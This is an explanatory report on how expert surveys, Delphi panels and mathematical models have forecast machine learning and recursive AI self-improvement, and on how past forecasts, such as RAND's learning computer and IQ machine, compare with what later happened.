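For information technology, an average of 77.6 per cent of the 1997 respondents named the United States as a leading country, 50.9 per cent named Japan and 17.6 per cent named the European Union (respondents could name more than one). For the software that rewrites itself, 87 per cent named the United States and 28 per cent named Japan. Because the survey now counted a technology as realised if it was achieved anywhere in the world, the Japanese panel was largely forecasting what American laboratories would do. Its members could read American papers and meet American researchers, but they knew less about unpublished work than the people doing it.

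### How artificial intelligence dropped out of the surveys

Japan's foresight exercises used only Delphi surveys until the seventh, when the organisers began to broaden the methods (Cuhls, *Shaping the Future*, 2016). The seventh survey covered 2001 to 2030, and *The Seventh Technology Foresight* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2012) describes an effort to add the needs of society and the economy to a list that had started from technology.

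Over the same period, artificial intelligence almost disappeared from the questionnaires. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, NISTEP researchers 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) searched every edition for items containing the Japanese term for artificial intelligence or the abbreviation "AI". They found 13 in the fourth survey, 14 in the fifth, then 10, 5 and 1 in the next three, and none in the ninth, which NISTEP completed in 2010. The number rose to 6 in 2015 and 44 in 2025.

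Between the 1997 and 2005 surveys, the number of items naming artificial intelligence fell from ten to one, while the total number of items fell by only a fifth, from 1,072 to 858. 岸本 and 富澤 connect the two peaks with waves of enthusiasm for the field. They note that committees choose the items a few years before publication, so each edition reflects somewhat earlier attitudes.

By 2005, only the chip that understands emotions remained. Respondents also rated each item's importance, and NISTEP turned the ratings into an index with a maximum of 100. The chip scored 64 in 1997, 59 in the seventh survey and 49 in the eighth, and the organisers then dropped it. An item from the 1980s, on artificial intelligence that would imitate the brain's process of thinking, scored 77 in the fourth survey and 69 in the fifth before it too disappeared.

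A keyword search measures how popular a term is and can miss the subject itself. The items 岸本 and 富澤 found don't include the software that rewrites itself, because its description doesn't use the words "artificial intelligence". They don't include the learning knowledge base either. The empty result for 2010 therefore shows how unfashionable the term had become, but it doesn't prove that the organisers had stopped asking about machines that learn.

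A panel can only date the developments its organisers ask about, so a missing item does not mean that the panel expected nothing to happen. An expert in 2005 who expected great advances in machine learning within ten years had few places on the form to record that view, and readers of the results would not have known that anyone held it.

NISTEP's 2005 survey of about 2,300 experts improved on its predecessors by asking separately when each technology would work and when society would be using it. Firschein and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction in 1973.

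### Gaines's stack of learning curves

Some forecasters doubted that lists of dated items were useful. In the mid-1980s Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw, computer scientists at the University of Calgary in Canada, proposed forecasting the whole industry with a single model. In *A Learning Model for Forecasting the Future of Information Technology*, they argued that projecting particular technologies more than a few years ahead was meaningless because the technical press reported several major surprises every month.

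They blamed this on the direction of the reasoning. A forecaster who extrapolates assumes that the past determines the future, as if technology developed by itself. Gaines and Shaw thought that society had goals, and that industry chose the available technologies that best met them. Society changes much more slowly than technology, so its goals are a steadier guide for long-range forecasts. A forecaster who knows that people want to send messages instantly can predict that some device will let them, but it is much harder to predict whether the device will use wires, radio or light. In their words, the model "predicts the necessary achievements but not the means".

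To turn this into a forecast, Gaines and Shaw treated the growth of a technology as a form of learning, in which people make distinctions, form expectations and revise them when events surprise them. An engineer who finds that a new chip runs 10 per cent slower than expected may only need to correct one number. If every chip of that type stops improving, the engineer has to abandon the rule used to predict them all, and perhaps look for a better way of choosing rules. Gaines and Shaw arranged these kinds of revision in a hierarchy of six levels and applied it to both individuals and whole societies.

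They described information technology as "a tiered succession of learning curves". On a learning curve, progress is slow while people find out what works, then fast, then slow again as the subject matures. The curves form tiers because each technology depends on those below it. Programming languages need reliable computers, for instance, and a program that advises doctors needs a programming language.

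A forecaster could get a date from such a stack by estimating the delay between one tier and the next. As an invented example, suppose that the lowest tier reached the middle of its curve in 1955 and that each tier follows twelve years after the one below. The fifth tier would then reach its own midpoint in

1955 + 4 × 12 = 2003.

If learning machines belonged on the sixth tier, their date would be 2015. A forecaster using this method has to work out what must exist before a machine can learn, which respondents to a Delphi survey don't need to do. But the result depends heavily on the tier the forecaster assigns to each technology. Samuel's program learned in the 1950s, when most of the tiers above basic electronics barely existed, so a date for "machine learning" in this scheme would have to mark when the field matured rather than when it first succeeded.

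Gaines and Shaw gave a reason to expect learning to mature late. Conventional computers rely on deduction, which draws valid conclusions from valid data and has a firm theory behind it. Learning relies on induction, which uses data to predict what nobody has observed yet. People understood induction far less well, and philosophers had argued since David Hume in the eighteenth century about whether anything could justify it. An industry can use a method it cannot justify, but it will probably advance more by trial and error.

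The hierarchy can also be used to separate learning from self-improvement, though Gaines and Shaw had a different purpose. A program that corrects its predictions changes only the lower levels. If it also changed how it chose between models, it would be changing its own method of learning.

They rejected forecasts that extrapolate technology, yet they extrapolated their own model. They would defend this by saying that a pattern found across many technologies is more stable than the price or speed of any one device. That is plausible, but a forecaster who fits curves to past successes already knows which technologies succeeded, and in the 1980s nobody knew whether machine learning would.

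### A year and a probability

Researchers at George Washington University returned to forecasting individual technologies but asked for more information about each. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* (Halal, Kull and Leffmann, 1999) covers 85 technologies in twelve fields, including computer software, manufacturing and robotics. William Halal's team found them by scanning for signs of new developments. A Delphi-type panel then estimated the year each would arrive, how likely it was to do so, how large its market would be and which country would lead it. By 1999 the team had carried out four rounds in eight years and compared the answers over time.

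A probability attached to a year can mean two things. Suppose a hypothetical panel gives the year 2010 and a probability of 60 per cent for a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. On the simpler reading, the panel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the program will exist by 2010, so the year by which it sees a 50 per cent chance is slightly earlier.

On the other reading, the panel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the program will ever exist, and 2010 is the middle date if it does. The chance of seeing it by 2010 is then only

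0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3,

or 30 per cent. The fifty-per-cent year comes when the program has used up 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent, of its chances of arriving, which could be decades later. With an overall probability of 40 per cent, there would be no fifty-per-cent year at all. RAND's panel had faced the same problem with respondents who answered "never", and a separate probability at least makes such doubts visible.

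Samuel's checkers player had adjusted its behaviour by trial and error forty years before Halal's panel met. An item about programs that do this is therefore a forecast only if it refers to something more, such as routine use in business, and respondents agree on what that is.

Halal continued the work in a project called TechCast. *The Future of the Future*, an article in the trade magazine KMWorld, reports that after 15 years of using the method, TechCast's forecasts for the same technology had varied by about three years either way on average, even though the panel's membership had changed. This mainly shows that the forecasts were consistent, though the article presents it as an answer to the question of accuracy. A panel could name 2010 in every round and still be wrong by 15 years if the technology arrived in 2025. TechCast also reported that several technologies had arrived roughly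 within three years of the forecast date. This is better evidence of accuracy, although these may be a small share of the technologies it forecast, and the technologies that arrive first are usually the easiest to foresee.

Halal later predicted a much more ambitious machine, general artificial intelligence comparable to humans, by 2040. He made the forecast at an American military technology symposium, according to Cooper's *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience*. He also predicted that a $1,000 computer would have the power of the brain by 2020. Unlike Kahn and Wiener, he expected a twenty-year gap between sufficient computer capacity and human-level ability.

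### British Telecom's futurologist

British Telecom (BT) employed Ian Pearson as a "futurologist" at Adastral Park, its research centre near Ipswich, and published timelines of future technology under his name. A timeline is easy to read and quote because it shows when its author expects each development. Like Good's guess of 1978, and unlike a Delphi study, it has no panel whose disagreements a reader could inspect, so its value depends on the author's knowledge of the subject.

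Pearson told journalists at a briefing that he could not operate half the software on his own computer, and asked what chance the average person had, according to the technology news site Silicon Republic. He thought information technology would keep changing how people lived and worked only if it became much easier to use.

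## What have expert surveys since 2010 forecast about machine self-improvement?

Since about 2010, survey organisers have asked less often when machines will learn and more often how fast they would advance after matching people. In 2012 and 2013, a group of AI experts gave a median estimate of a 10 per cent chance that machines would go from human level to far above it within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that they would do so within thirty. In October 2026, about a quarter of the researchers in a small poll said recursive self-improvement already existed. Between these two surveys, few organisers asked about self-improvement directly, so readers have to infer what experts expected from the dates they gave for related events.

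### From learning to research

In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in the United States, were still asking for the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of 123 people who voted, 50 chose more than fifty years and another 50 chose "never". Samuel's program had learned half a century earlier, so these voters must have had in mind learning as broad as a person's.

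Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a human's. Respondents gave a fifty-per-cent chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. A machine that could do such research could presumably also work on AI, which is the starting point of Good's argument.

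A single date for when machines will take over AI research leaves out the most important part of the forecast, which is how fast progress will be afterwards. Two people might both expect the takeover in 2035, but one might think the machines will then make ten years' progress in one year, while the other thinks they will need nine because experiments still take time. These two people could have given identical answers to every question from RAND, IBM or the Japanese panels, so survey organisers have to ask about speed to tell them apart.

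More people now take that question seriously than in Good's time. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its co-authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate some AI R&D.

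### How long from human level to far beyond it?

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the first large survey to ask about speed. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, then published a short account in 2014 and the full results in 2016.

Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty. The last two columns of the table show the median answers.

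| Group | Replies | Fifty-per-cent year for HLMI | Far above humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
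| **All** | **170 of 549 (31%)** | **2040** | **10%** | **75%** |

Because the question about speed assumed that HLMI would exist, even the seven respondents who ticked "never" for the fifty-per-cent year could answer it.

The questionnaire did not mention how machines would become so much better. Müller and Bostrom's introduction described machines creating more intelligent machines, but a respondent could answer "75 per cent" while expecting human engineers to do all the work. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined "superintelligence" more narrowly, as HLMI that recursively improves itself, which would exclude a highly intelligent machine designed entirely by people.

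The two-year figure is closer to a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because people would have little time to make large improvements themselves. But a company might also reach the higher level by running the same design on more computers.

The overall figures also depend on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and their median for HLMI was also the median for the whole survey. They gave a 90 per cent chance of far superhuman machines within thirty years, while the most-cited authors gave only 50 per cent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) made this criticism, counting only the 29 most-cited authors who replied as leading experts. People who attend a conference on general AI usually already believe it is possible. But highly cited researchers may never have thought about how fast machines might improve,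 and only 29 of them replied.

Müller and Bostrom's role may have affected who took part in their survey. They had organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew their first two groups, and their invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in his book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then did. The dates these three gave did not suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

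In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent a question about superintelligence to a different sample, 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* notes that his results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Like IBM's organisers, Etzioni offered periods instead of years: the next ten years, 10–25 years, more than 25 years, and never.

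Respondents to the 2012–13 survey could choose several kinds of research that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science (the study of how minds work) was chosen by 48 per cent, artificial neural networks by 40 per cent, large datasets by 36 per cent, and methods that nobody yet knew by nearly a third. The support for cognitive science resembles the view of the Japanese panels, which had expected engineers to copy the brain after scientists had explained it.

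### Dates that came closer

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a larger series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 survey went to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023, the team invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

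According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that edition were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Like Japan's repeated items, they show whether a date moves closer as time passes:

| Answers collected | Fifty-per-cent year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

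The forecast dates for Japan's repeated computing items had moved later, but the AI Impacts dates moved earlier. The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, an average of more than three years per year.

The fall was uneven. The forecast date barely changed in the first six years, so the wait shortened mainly because time passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The organisers also widened the sample in 2023, so the change in respondents may account for some of the shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, and its journal version reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts were overrepresented, although interest in the subject can still vary within a group.

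Grace's team collected the answers for the latest edition in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059 instead of the usual 2060, a negligible difference.

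The organisers thought their sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which the sample was drawn. This is a serious gap for a forecast of self-improvement, since those researchers are the first to see how much of their work a machine can do. Another weakness is that the figures were 21 months old when they appeared, and no respondent had seen any system released in 2025 or 2026.

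### Tasks and occupations

The dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys depend heavily on which milestone respondents are asked about. In the 2023 edition, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Vive USA news article on the survey, gives 2116 as the equivalent date for the automation of every occupation. In the 2024 edition, the dates were 2042 and 2098, narrowing the gap from 69 years to 56.

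These answers are hard to reconcile. A court interpreter listens, translates, checks unclear phrases and explains them to a judge. If machines can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, they can do the interpreter's job. The same holds for other jobs, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The question about occupations was about whether full automation would be technically possible, so respondents had no reason to add decades for laws or customers' preferences.

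The organisers said it was unclear why the gap was so large, though differences in definition and wording may have contributed. Respondents may have pictured "every task" as a list of separate exercises, like the tests researchers give to AI systems, and "every occupation" as a particular surgeon or teacher working a long day. Quoting only the task date makes the same respondents look more than half a century more optimistic than quoting only the occupation date.

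Neither date is a forecast of when machines will take over AI research. In principle, AI research could be among the first jobs to be automated, long before plumbing or surgery, and a respondent who expected that could still have answered "2098" for all occupations. The 2023 edition included one milestone close to AI research. Respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 an AI system would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model without help. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights.

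A machine that fine-tunes another does part of an AI researcher's work. But if it adapts a model to answer questions about tax, the new model may be no better at training its successor, in which case the improvement isn't recursive. To forecast recursive self-improvement, the organisers would also have to ask whether the machine could choose changes that make the next round of research faster.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute asked

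The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about AI research and development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) explains that the organisers wanted forecasts about whether AI's contribution to its own development would cause an explosion in its abilities.

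The published highlights mostly concern indirect signs of machine self-improvement. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The experts also expected the share of new staff at large technology companies with no more than a year's experience to remain at about 7 per cent until 2040. They forecast that the capacity of very large data centres would rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

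Each of these figures could change for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Companies may hire fewer beginners because interest rates are high, and investors may be funding data centres in a bubble, as some panelists suspected. Progress could also speed up sharply without much effect on hiring. Such forecasts are easy to check, but even together they do not show how quickly machines would improve one another.

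METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took a more direct approach in a pilot survey with the institute (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. The format resembles Müller and Bostrom's, with AI research in place of "most professions". The panel had only eighteen members, about as many as RAND's automation panel, so a few people's views could easily have shifted its medians.

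### The conditions behind 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The result can be summarised as one year, 2050, but that year applies only to AGI as the survey defined it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

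The organisers asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that this system existed, and for the year in which they would agree if that happened. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

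By the same calculation as for the George Washington University forecasts, someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 per cent. Without the condition, they would put the chance at 50 per cent by about 2057. That is when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate, because the medians come from separate answers and perhaps no panelist gave both.

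The institute's panel dated AGI eight years later than AI Impacts respondents dated HLMI, in a survey held more than a year afterwards. This is surprising because AGI is, on most readings, the easier achievement. The institute's AGI does not have to do physical work and may cost more than a person, whereas HLMI must do everything more cheaply than a person. The gap may arise because the panels differ in membership, or because agreement among panelists could lag behind the technology. The definitions may also matter, since the institute defined AGI by occupations, and AI Impacts respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

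Experts in the same survey also forecast how fast AI would progress. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030.

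From 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months is a doubling about every seven months. From 3.4 to 8 hours takes only

log₂(8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.2

further doublings, which the panel spread over three or four years. Taken together, its medians imply that progress would slow to one doubling about every three years, just when machines would be doing more of the research. Few respondents probably worked this out, and one who expected a slowdown would have needed a reason for it, such as a shortage of chips. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

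The medians also hide wide disagreement among the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites an earlier round in which the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Experts who disagree this much about what a machine researcher could do would have little basis for agreeing on how quickly it could improve AI.

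### A poll that named recursive self-improvement

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research when recursive self-improvement would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that 26.2 per cent thought it existed already. Another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9 per cent thought it would never arrive.

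Almost half of the respondents, 47.6 per cent, expected recursive self-improvement by late 2028. The poll defined this as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human intervention. The definition did not require each gain to make the next one easier or faster. Respondents could also disagree about how much help counts. If a company's model writes most of the code for its successor while people choose the experiments, researchers might disagree about whether the process has begun.

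Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), a French account of the poll, describes the same quarter as thinking that recursive self-improvement is already possible, a weaker claim than that it exists. Either way, most of these respondents did not think self-improvement had led to the superintelligence Good predicted. Only 5.9 per cent said superintelligence existed, and 69.6 per cent thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

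Other organisers still use the Delphi method for AI, but for different questions. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts, over three rounds, how likely 24 kinds of risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Delphi's exchange of reasons might have been especially useful in the Cybernews poll, where people who said "already" and those who said "in twenty years" may have been thinking of different machines.

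### Replacing the panel with a model

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, derives its forecast dates from a mathematical model. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

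A simplified calculation shows how such a model works. The forecaster decides how long a time horizon an AI system needs before it can replace a company's programmers, then estimates how fast the horizon doubles. Suppose the horizon is now 3 hours, the requirement is one working year of 2,000 hours, and each doubling takes four months. The wait is

4 × log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 4 × 9.4 ≈ 38 months.

If the requirement is three working years, the wait is about 44 months. If the requirement stays at one year but each doubling takes seven months, the wait is about 66 months. A small error in the growth rate can therefore change the wait more than a large error in the requirement.

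Self-improvement enters when AI speeds up the research that lengthens the horizon. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the wait for a one-year horizon falls from 38 months to about 25. With the same numbers, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

months, which is an intelligence explosion on paper. No real process could continue that way, because chips, electricity and experiments would eventually limit it. 一色 attributes the later dates of December 2025 to limits of this kind, but the AI Futures Project itself put much of the change down to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding.

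During 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast from the 2030s back to 2027, the date of its original scenario. In its first update of the year, the group wrote that AI had progressed faster at programming than it had expected. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In November the group published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

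Kokotajlo's revision shows how much a model still depends on judgement. He estimated the necessary horizon, just as RAND panelists estimated the year of the IQ machine. But he had to state the number he used, so a critic can replace it and recalculate the date. When a panel's median moves by five years, readers often cannot tell whether respondents changed their minds about algorithms, chips or the meaning of the question. A panel does draw on many separate opinions, however, while a model's result depends on the few assumptions its builders chose.

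In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November update but thought the group had gone too far. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He also warned that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can produce very different dates.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objected to the measurements themselves. He argued that time horizons come from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than most real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he found that AI could reliably handle only much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His data include little or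 nothing from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures. In the calculation above, starting from one hour instead of three would delay automated coding by only about six months, but a doubling time of a year would delay it from 2029 into the mid-2030s.

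## When did machines that learn arrive, compared with the forecast dates?

Many of the years that earlier panels forecast have passed, but most dates in the latest surveys are still in the future. RAND's panel expected factories to be producing learning computers by 1986. On a loose reading of that forecast, such machines went on sale in 1990 and became common soon after 2000. On a strict reading they arrived in 2022, and on the strictest they have not arrived yet. The same panel expected a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test by 1990, which came at least 33 years late.

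### A rule for scoring

An invention usually has three dates worth recording. The first laboratory demonstration is the year someone publicly showed a machine doing what the item describes. First commercial use is the year a firm sold such a machine or relied on it in its ordinary work. Widespread use is the year by which the machine had become ordinary for the people or firms the item concerns. This last date is a matter of degree and could be off by several years.

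Each date has its own error,

error = realisation date − median forecast,

so a positive number means that the machine came later than the panel expected. If a panel had forecast 1985 for the imaginary post-sorting robot, which worked in a laboratory in 1980 and reached its first post office in 1992, the errors would be −5 and +7 years. A critic could call the same forecast too cautious or too hopeful.

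Which error matters most depends on the item's wording. RAND's item refers to "construction on a production line", so the error against the commercial date matters most. A machine that already existed when the panel met gets no laboratory score, because nobody was forecasting it. If the forecast event has not happened by October 2026, the error is at least 2026 minus the median forecast year. The scores are not adjusted for a forecast's own influence, although Wylie warned that forecasts of desirable results tend to fulfil themselves.

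In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) looked back at the 1964 study for RAND and counted automated language translators among the predictions that came true, without saying when. The automation panel had asked for a translator with correct grammar, and the item's place on Gordon and Helmer's chart puts the median forecast no later than 1979. The US Air Force was using a rule-based translator by 1970, but people had to correct its output heavily. In 2016, Google Translate began switching to neural networks, which write much more grammatical sentences. If the median was 1979, the prediction came true nine years early if the Air Force system counts, or 37 years late if only Google's neural system does.

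### RAND's learning computer, read loosely and strictly

Read loosely, the item on computers with "motivation by education" describes a mass-produced machine that its buyer can train. Laboratories had such machines before the panel met. A good candidate for the first commercial one is DragonDictate, a dictation program for personal computers that Dragon Systems put on sale in 1990. It adapted to its owner's voice, so two identical copies behaved differently after a few weeks with different owners. That matches the "individual differences" in the panel's second questionnaire. The error is

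1990 − 1986 = +4 years.

DragonDictate cost thousands of dollars and few people owned it. By 2002, Apple's computers came with a junk-mail filter that learned from the messages each owner marked, and other mail programs soon had similar filters. This puts widespread use at about 2002, an error of +16 years. The panel did not say how much of the machine's behaviour had to come from education, so a stricter reading could exclude an ordinary computer with only one program that learned.

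Read strictly, "motivation" means the computer acquires its goals from its teachers. A junk-mail filter fails this test because its programmers fixed its goal of separating junk from other mail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) came much closer. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred from each pair. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot's own network learned to behave in ways that the first network scored highly. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for a good one.

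OpenAI used the same technique to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. On this reading, the errors are +31 years for the laboratory date and +36 for the commercial date. The laboratory date is disputable, because researchers had been inferring goals from human demonstrations since the early 2000s. A generous judge could move it to 2004 without changing the commercial date. A network that produces highly rated answers also may not have a motive at all, and if the item requires a wish in the human sense, no date can satisfy it.

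ChatGPT also does not meet one part of the item, because the people who teach it work for OpenAI and its contractors, and every customer uses the same trained model. The strictest reading requires each machine to acquire and keep its own goals from its owner's teaching. No manufacturer has sold such a computer in quantity, so on this reading the error is at least +40 years.

### The IQ test, and a table that dates it to 2016

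The IQ item is easier to judge. Its final wording required a machine to answer questions "printed in English and possibly accompanied by diagrams" and score above 150. On the widely used Wechsler tests, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 150 is about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches.

Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist, gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a Wechsler test and described the result in *Scientific American* in March 2023. He estimated its verbal IQ at 155. On a loose reading, this satisfies the item with an error of

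2023 − 1990 = +33 years.

The panel's quartile range ended in 2000, so about three-quarters of the answers were at least 23 years too early.

There are reasons to read the forecast more strictly. ChatGPT could not take the parts of the test that use pictures and blocks, and its training text may have included some of the questions. Roivainen also found that it could not answer when he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. Models still had trouble with diagrams two years later. On the website Tracking AI, Maxim Lott reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on an online test of visual puzzles from Mensa Norway when he described the puzzles in words. It scored about 116 on similar puzzles that had never been online. The Mensa test stops at 145, so no machine could meet RAND's standard on it. On the strict reading, the error is at least +36.

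An unsigned table comparing RAND's forecasts with later events gives 2016 as the date for the IQ machine and appears to give no date for the learning computer. The table does not appear to come from RAND's own retrospective, because Bauman assesses the forecasts in prose and mentions neither machine.

The 2016 date in the table is hard to defend. The year's most famous AI result was the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but winning at Go doesn't show that a program can do well on an IQ test. At a conference that year, Wang and colleagues presented a program that did slightly better on verbal IQ questions than the average online worker who tried them. In 2017, Andrew Lovett and Kenneth Forbus reported that their program had reached the 75th percentile of American adults on Raven's matrices, a standard test in which people complete a visual pattern.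 That corresponds to an IQ of about 110, which is 40 points short of RAND's standard.

The blank beside the learning computer is easier to understand. It is correct on the strictest reading of the item, because no such machine ever arrived. Alternatively, whoever made the table may not have known what the item described. Neither explanation justifies counting the item as a failure, because on the loose reading it was among the panel's better forecasts.

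### How machines came to learn their own features

Samuel's checkers program could not generate its own features. Most of the later dates in this section depended on solving that problem.

A network with several layers can form its own features if training adjusts the early layers as well as the last one. This requires calculating how much each early weight contributed to a mistake. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how useful one method, backpropagation, could be for this in *Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors*, though others had derived its mathematics earlier.

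Take the smallest possible case, in which an input *x* passes through two weights in turn, so that

output = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *x*.

Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0.4. The output is 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.8 too low. A small increase in *w*₁ raises the output by 0.4 times as much, because the signal still has to pass through *w*₂. A small increase in *w*₂ raises it by 0.5 times as much. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the shortfall and to that weight's influence. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are

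*w*₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.66

*w*₂ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

and the output rises to 0.66 × 0.60 ≈ 0.40. Repeating the step brings it closer to 1. In a large network the calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, so the cost stays manageable even with billions of weights.

Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network on the relationships in two family trees. Some of its inner units came to represent a person's generation, nationality or branch of the family, although the researchers had not supplied any of these as features.

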